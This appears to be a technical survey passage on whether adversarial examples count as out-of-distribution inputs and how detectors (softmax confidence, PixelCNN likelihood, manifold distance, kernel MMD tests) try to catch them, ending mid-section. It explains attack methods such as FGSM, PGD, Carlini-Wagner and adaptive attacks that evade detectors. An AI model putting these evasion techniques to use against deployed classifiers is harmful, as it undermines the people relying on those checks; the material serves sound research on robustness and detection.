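# Adversarial examples as out-of-distribution inputs, and detectors meant to catch both

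## What adversarial examples, out-of-distribution inputs and detectors are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a truck given to a program built to tell cats from dogs. Classifiers fail on both, often with high confidence. A detector is a rule that accepts or rejects each input, which engineers use to try to catch both kinds before anyone acts on the classifier's output. If adversarial examples are OOD, a good OOD detector should flag them too, so a single detector could detect both. Whether they are OOD depends partly on the definition, and researchers use several incompatible ones.

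### Classifiers, features and confidence

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. These are neural networks that take an image as a list of pixel values, usually between 0 and 1, and return one label from a fixed list. The network works in layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous one by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function (typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero). The outputs of the hidden layers, between the image and the final answer, are the network's features, and many detectors look at these instead of the raw pixels. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit $Z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

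$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $F_i$ is the label, and that largest value is the softmax confidence.

The confidence can be much higher than the probability that the label is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so even a modest gap between them can produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Still, confidence tends to be lower on strange inputs than on correctly classified ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel built a usable detector from that difference alone.

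Four image collections recur in the experiments. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour photographs of digits on buildings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, uses SVHN as one of the easier sources of OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

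### Adversarial examples and three ways to make them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in deep networks. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. These errors depend on more than the size of the change. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A fair share of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate images. This property, called transferability, helps attackers who have no access to the target network.

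More exactly, let $x$ be a clean input, meaning one from the ordinary data source that no attacker has altered, and let $y$ be its true label. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$ to which the classifier gives a label other than $y$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Some definitions are looser. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) counts any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

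The budget must be defined using a particular distance. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two can differ greatly. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of about 0.55, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by either measure. Neither is a perfect measure of what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

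Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter using only a linear function. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The L∞ distance stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but the change in the sum grows with the number of pixels.

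Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same idea to a whole network. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the right label. The attacker computes how $L$ responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

That takes a single step. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their best-known picture, an ImageNet classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change too small to see.

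FGSM relies on the gradient at one point, and the loss of a deep network bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

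If a step takes the image outside the budget, the operation $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest point within the budget. The attacker can repeat the run from different random points near $x$ and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM understates the worst case. Testing a detector only against FGSM is therefore a weak test.

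Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack drops the fixed budget and looks for the closest image that the classifier will give a chosen wrong label $t$. In the L2 form that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, later used against detectors, the attacker minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second term falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once it exceeds that logit by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change. A binary search finds a $c$ that balances the two terms. This attack nearly always succeeds on an undefended network, so researchers usually report the size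 of the change rather than the success rate.

### Three senses of "out of distribution"

If we treat the training images as draws from a distribution with density $p$, then one sense in which an input $x$ can be OOD is that $p(x)$ is very small, making it an outlier. Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. both suggested that adversarial examples lie in such low-density regions, and later experiments tested this hypothesis.

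An input can come from a different distribution and still have high density under the training distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data follow one with mean 0 and a tiny variance $\sigma^2$. The foreign points cluster near zero, where the training density is highest, so their average log density under the training distribution is higher than that of the training data itself, by $(1 - \sigma^2)/2$. Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect with real images: a density model fitted to CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. In many dimensions, a normal distribution is densest at its centre, but samples almost never land near there, so an input can have high density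 and still look unlike anything in the training set.

In research on OOD detection, an OOD input is most often one from a class absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts its test images this way, so a blurry photograph of a dog is in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates this semantic shift, such as the appearance of a bicycle when the system has no label for it, from covariate shift, such as familiar objects appearing at night. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list adversarial examples under covariate shift and say that OOD detection mainly targets semantic shift, so adversarial examples are not OOD under the most common definition.

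The use of "OOD" is not entirely consistent, even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues also propose a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. They call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its mass falls where the training distribution has almost none. Under this definition, photographs of dogs are OOD if they are so blurred that the training source would never produce them, yet the benchmark counts blurry dogs as in-distribution.

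In its broadest sense, "out-of-distribution" covers any change in the process that produces test inputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) uses "distribution shift" for any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Such a shift is a property of the source of the inputs, so a single image may not reveal it. For example, if the training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the test source produces only cats, the distribution has shifted even though every picture looks ordinary. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore looks for shifts with two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of inputs came from the same distribution.

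Suppose an attacker runs PGD on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat until the classifier outputs "dog". The image still shows a cat, which is a training class, so it is in-distribution in the new-class sense. It is OOD in the changed-process sense because the attacker now alters images between the camera and the classifier, but showing this would take a batch of such images. Whether it is OOD in the low-density sense depends on $p$ at that point, which has to be estimated because nobody knows $p$ for photographs.

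Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, think the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is too ambiguous to judge detectors by. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the images leave the distribution, and the classifier labelled one of the cats correctly even at the brightest level. A detector that rejected that image as OOD would discard a correct prediction. They prefer to judge a detector by whether it rejects the classifier's errors. An adversarial example is an error by definition, so by their standard the detector should always reject it. This standard doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a detector from training data alone.

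### Detectors, and attackers who know about them

Most detectors compute a score for how unusual an input looks and reject the input if the score passes a threshold. The score might be low softmax confidence, or distance from the training images in feature space. How well it works depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place.
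- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope that the examples transfer.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can search for an image that fools classifier and detector together.

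An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector, typically by adding the detector's output to the quantity that the attacker minimises. The zero-knowledge test is the easiest to pass, and a detector that fails it will also fail against the other two attackers. Passing it is weak evidence that the detector is secure, because a motivated attacker may well read the paper that describes the defence.

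Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish attacks that make the classifier mislabel an image from attacks on the OOD detector, which make it accept a novel input as familiar or reject a familiar one. A system that resists one kind of attack does not necessarily resist the other.

### Detection rates, false alarms and base rates

The detection rate is the share of adversarial or novel inputs that the detector rejects. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. A stricter threshold raises both, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial or novel input gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks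 and Gimpel's confidence detector reached 95% at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 85% at telling MNIST digits from printed letters.

The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so many papers also report the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate. Neither figure accounts for how common unusual inputs are, which is a serious omission for anyone who has to respond to the alarms.

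Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only about 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are real. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, the same detector would look excellent because 95% of its alarms would be real.

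A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 adversarial inputs, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins well before adversarial images were a topic. Suppose a system logs a million records a day, and 20 of them are traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that misses none of the 20 needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. An attacker can raise the base rate by sending thousands of attempts, but one who needs only a single success has good reason to send few.

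## Do adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, close to almost every natural image but hard to find by sampling randomly around it. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A randomly picked real number is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. If the comparison holds, a random test set will contain hardly any adversarial examples, and a network can score very well while having an error right next to each image it classifies correctly. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such errors occur.

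*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier of real numbers that puts positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers in the class "+", and everything else in the other class. If the right answer is the number's sign, this classifier is correct with probability 1, though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. The paper objects that the analogy does not explain how training would produce such a strange rule in a deep network.

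Goodfellow and colleagues likewise compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, since they work well on natural data but fail at points of low probability. The idea was attractive because, if adversarial examples lie at such points, an engineer with a good enough estimate of the data density could detect them without knowing anything about the attack.

### Measuring the likelihood of attacked images

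Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the idea using a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row. The product of these predictions is the likelihood of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They trained the PixelCNN only on clean CIFAR-10 images. Then they attacked a separate classifier that was 92% accurate, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared the likelihoods the PixelCNN gave to the attacked and clean images.

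To turn a likelihood into a test, they ranked each new image among the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is

$$\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, a new image that is at least as likely as only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. If the new image comes from the training distribution, every rank is equally probable, so a detector that rejects images with p-values below 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 5%. This test works on a single image, while the two-sample tests in the next sections need a batch.

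The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, as they should be if the PixelCNN generalizes well. Those of attacked images were mostly much lower. The difference was clearest for FGSM and an iterated version of it that closely resembles PGD. It was smaller but still visible for the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that causes an error. So the likelihood seems to depend largely on how much the attacker altered the image.

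Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood. Song and colleagues measured this in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood averaged over the colour values, so a higher number means a less likely image. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits, compared with 9,874 of the same images with noise added. A detector with its threshold at 4.5 bits would therefore reject nearly all the noisy images. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, so most of those rejections would discard a correct prediction.

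Song and colleagues replied that classifiers are robust to noise because of how they happen to extrapolate, not because the data guarantee it. To show this, they described a classifier that behaves normally on images below 4.5 bits and guesses on those above. They estimated that it would get about 90.6% accuracy on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. A classifier can therefore do anything in low-probability regions without losing much test accuracy. This makes errors there possible, but it doesn't explain why real networks make so many errors in the attacker's direction and so few in random ones.

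None of the attacks in this comparison tried to keep the likelihood high. Song and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately and expected the changes that fool one to have little to do with those that fool the other. They relied on this assumption in a defence, also called PixelDefend, which moves each image towards higher likelihood before classifying it. At the same budget of 8 out of 255, an ordinary classifier with this defence kept 46% accuracy, and their own attempts to attack the combined system failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a better attack that reduced the accuracy to 9%. That attack targeted the defence, not the p-value test, but it gives reason to doubt that the two models are hard to fool together.

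### Errors on the data surface itself

Many researchers instead state the hypothesis geometrically, as the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Most arrays of pixel values look like static, and natural images plausibly lie on or near this manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample using artificial data whose distribution is known exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The density is uniform on each sphere, so neither has low-density regions. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

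They then attacked the classifier with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its own sphere. Any point this attack finds is therefore a legitimate data point with an unchanged true label. The attack still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

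Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be this close unless they are extraordinarily rare. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and $d$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then for any classifier with at least 50% accuracy there,

$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$.

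The proof starts from the arrangement of errors that is best for the defender, a single round cap at a pole. An isoperimetric theorem shows that no other arrangement of the same area keeps the errors farther from the rest of the sphere. But on a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points are close to the equator, whichever pole we choose. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10, so the average point is only about 0.10 from an error. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the maximum the bound allows.

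On this dataset, nearly every error is a small step away from some correctly classified point. An adversarial example is therefore just a test error found by deliberate search, and it has no mark of tampering for a detector to find.

It's much less clear that this carries over to images. The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect classifier exists for the spheres because it only has to measure a point's distance from the center. Gilmer and colleagues trained one by giving an unlimited supply of data to a network that squares its hidden values. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gets a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an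 image to the nearest error. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits allows far more robustness than that network had. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some broad families of distributions but avoidable if each class is sufficiently localized.

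The spheres are also unusual because a sphere in 500 dimensions is a surface of 499 dimensions, so a point can leave it only by moving inwards or outwards. By contrast, an attacker who changes a photograph probably has thousands of directions that leave the manifold and only a few that stay on it.

### Attacks that leave the surface and attacks that stay on it

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the direction in which ordinary attacks move images relative to the data manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew how they had made each image, they could search for the point on the manifold nearest to any adversarial example, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. For 4,377 adversarial examples from a PGD-style attack, that point was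 almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result with 3,837 adversarial examples on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

This is good evidence that standard attacks produce off-manifold images, but random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With letter and typeface fixed, the images vary in only six ways, while each image has 784 pixels. A random direction in 784 dimensions has on average less than 1% of its squared length along any six given dimensions. As Song and colleagues found with likelihoods, the test detects that the pixels have been disturbed, whether or not the disturbance fools the classifier.

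Stutz and colleagues then made attacks that stay on the manifold. They used a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, and let the attacker change the list instead of the pixels. They had an exact decoder for the typeface images. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generative model for each class so that the true label should not change. These attacks were significantly harder and usually altered the image more, but many succeeded. Typical changes included removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

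As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors. The weakness in this evidence is that the learned decoders only approximate the manifold. On photographs of faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold images did not look very realistic.

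If they are right, a detector that measures distance from the manifold could catch standard attacks but would accept on-manifold ones, which are more or less ordinary images. An attacker who knows about the detector can switch to on-manifold attacks, though these take more effort and change the image more visibly. The defender's more basic problem is modelling the manifold of real photographs well enough to measure distance from it.

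More recent work mostly supports the off-manifold picture for ordinary attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passed 90%. To estimate how many directions the samples vary in, they used the participation ratio, computed from the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal axes:

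$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 compared with about 20.

They argue that a region this large comes close to every image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can always make the network confidently classify it as a cat. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose to 3,072. The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, even for a prompt of meaningless letters.

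The figure of 3,060 needs some caution because the samples began as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and some of that variation probably remains in the result. A comparison across 18 networks is stronger evidence, though only a correlation. Networks whose regions had fewer dimensions also had higher robust accuracy, meaning they classified more test images correctly under every attack tried within the budget.

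Off-manifold effects also appear in a network's features. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial images shift CLIP's features into directions that clean images rarely use, and it builds a detector on this shift. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), attacks that drift off the manifold transfer poorly to other networks. To improve transfer, the paper proposes pulling the image back towards the manifold during the attack, for example by resizing it. This may also make the attack harder to detect.

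### Adversarial changes that carry information about the class

So far, the off-manifold view might suggest that adversarial changes are meaningless noise which happens to trigger a fault in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that this is at least partly wrong. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

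$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but small changes to the input can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using such features.

To show that these features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ for each training image, made a small adversarial change so that a standard classifier output $t$, and relabelled the image as $t$. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now labelled a cat became a training example of a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They chose $t$ at random in one version and by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats, in the other. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled images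 and tested it on the unaltered test set.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule for target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The lowest row of the table is the most convincing because, under the fixed rule, the visible content of each image suggests the wrong class. A network that had learned to recognize dogs by their shape would label dogs in the test set "cat". To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the small adversarial changes, so these changes contain patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

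The experiment with random targets is more open to objection. An attack aimed at "cat" might add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, and the new network could learn from that instead. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed rule with this problem in mind, because the rule ties robust features to the wrong label. They add that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks and that teach a new network nothing useful.

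The result from Ilyas and colleagues means that a detector cannot rely on adversarial changes being patterns that never occur in clean images. But it does not show that adversarial examples have high density, because they tested only whether the patterns predict a class, not whether the resulting images are typical of the data. An image with the outline of a dog and the fine texture of a cat may be very rare even if both parts are common, and a detector could in principle look for the mismatch.

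In a published comment on the experiment, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that adversarial examples are a form of distribution shift. They wrote that networks rely on superficial patterns that work on the training distribution but fail when conditions change, and that an attacker finds the worst such change. They pointed to networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only the high-frequency part of each photograph, which looks plain grey to people. They also warned that training against small adversarial changes can reduce accuracy under other shifts, in one case from 85.7% to 55.3% on foggy images. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small, bounded changes are only a tiny part of what a network should withstand.

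*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) makes the related argument that errors on adversarial images and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of one phenomenon. This fits well with the sense of OOD in which inputs come from a changed process, and it doesn't require any single adversarial image to be an outlier.

### Why low density is a doubtful test of novelty

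Even a perfect estimate of the density would not settle whether an input is novel, because density depends on how we write the input down. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for a change of coordinates. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible re-expression of $x$, then

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

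The density rises where $f$ squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart.

If the brightness $x$ of a pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere and no value is unusual. If we store the square of the brightness, $z = x^2$, the density of $z$ is $1/(2x)$, which is 5 at a brightness of 0.1 and 0.5 at a brightness of 1. A pixel of brightness 1 now looks ten times rarer than one of brightness 0.1, though the scene hasn't changed and we can recover $x$ from $z$. Le Lan and Dinh note that cameras and image processing apply transformations that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

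They prove that re-expressing the data can change its densities almost without limit. Given a strictly positive density on a convex space and any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible re-expression in which the density at each point equals $s(x)$. The construction stretches a single coordinate at a rate of $p_X(x)/s(x)$, and dividing $p_X(x)$ by that rate gives the new density, $s(x)$. A second result covers detectors that first map the data to a familiar distribution, such as a standard normal. In two or more dimensions, some re-expression leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two chosen points, such as an ordinary input and an outlier.

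In one example, black pixels are about 1,000 times more common than white ones but are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times larger, so both have the same density. A viewer would pick out the few white pixels as anomalies, but a density test flags a particular dark grey instead.

The dense but empty centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution is a separate problem. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples of a standard normal lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the centre, where the density is lower by a factor of roughly $e^{1536}$. A typicality test tries to fix this by rejecting densities that are too high as well as too low. It accepts $x$ only if

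$$\big|\log p(x) + H\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the distribution, and $\epsilon$ is here a tolerance, not a perturbation budget. This handles the centre of the normal distribution, but Le Lan and Dinh's results apply to typicality too, since it also uses the density.

These objections weaken PixelDefend's measurement without refuting it. Its PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling discrete values invertibly doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh say that their construction doesn't carry over directly to this case, though the choice of how to divide inputs into discrete values has a similar effect. The more practical problem is that the test rejects only inputs with low likelihoods. Such models can assign high densities to house numbers, so a detector of this kind could well flag a slightly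 altered cat for its pixel noise but accept a house number, which belongs to a new class.

Le Lan and Dinh prefer methods that score an input by a ratio of two densities, $p(x)/p_{\text{BG}}(x)$, where the background distribution $p_{\text{BG}}$ describes how anomalies are likely to look. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to specify the background distribution. For adversarial examples, this means either guessing which attack to expect or collecting a batch of suspect inputs and comparing it with clean data, as two-sample tests do.

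## The first kernel two-sample test for adversarial inputs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) proposed testing whether a batch of suspect inputs comes from the same distribution as the training data. The test works on the raw inputs, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack or look inside the classifier. It gives one result for the whole batch, which may show that an attack is under way but not which inputs the attacker altered. It therefore tests for OOD inputs in the changed-process sense.

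### Must adversarial examples have a different distribution?

Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must be distributed differently from the training data. A classifier sees a limited number of training examples, so it learns only an approximation of each class's true distribution. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, so it is consistent with the true distribution of dogs. But they reasoned that it can't follow the distribution the classifier learned, because then the classifier would label it correctly.

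This argument has a gap because the test compares adversarial inputs with the training data, not with what the classifier learned from it. Classifiers also mislabel some clean inputs, which come from the data distribution by definition, so a misclassified input is not necessarily out of distribution.

The conclusion can still hold for whole batches. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of clean inputs, and an attacker sends only inputs that it mislabels. Mislabelled inputs then have a probability of 1% under the clean distribution and 100% under the attacker's, so the two distributions are very different. This is true even for the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where every attacked point is a legitimate data point. But it would be equally true of a batch of ordinary photographs chosen because the classifier mislabels them. The defender also can't measure this difference directly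 without knowing the true labels. A practical test has to detect some other effect of the attack, and the argument doesn't prove that there is one large enough to detect.

Grosse and colleagues relied on the fact that some tests are consistent, meaning that their probability of missing a real difference falls to zero as the samples grow. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a test will work on a sample of 50 or 100. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the source of the test that Grosse and colleagues used, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give an example of a difference that no test can reliably detect at a fixed sample size. Suppose we draw 10,000 images from a distribution $p$ and store them. Let $q$ be the distribution that picks one of the stored images at random. The two distributions are different, since $q$ can only produce those 10,000 images. But if we draw 100 images from $q$,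 about 61% of the time there are no repeats, and the sample is then equivalent to 100 fresh draws from $p$. We can make repeats as rare as we like by storing more images.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two samples, the test needs a number that measures how far apart they are. The difference between their averages isn't enough, because two distributions can have the same mean and still differ in spread or shape. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead considers many functions $f$ of the input and takes the largest difference in their average values:

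$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{f}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big)$$

If $f$ could be any function at all, it could fit every accident of a finite sample, so the definition allows only functions that are smooth in a sense set by a kernel. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a measure of how similar two inputs are. Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

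which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. Gretton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a normal and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The best $f$ is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

Nobody has to search for the best $f$, because the squared MMD reduces to averages of the kernel. With samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the usual estimate is

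$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

This adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. The estimate is biased upwards because the within-sample averages include each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1.

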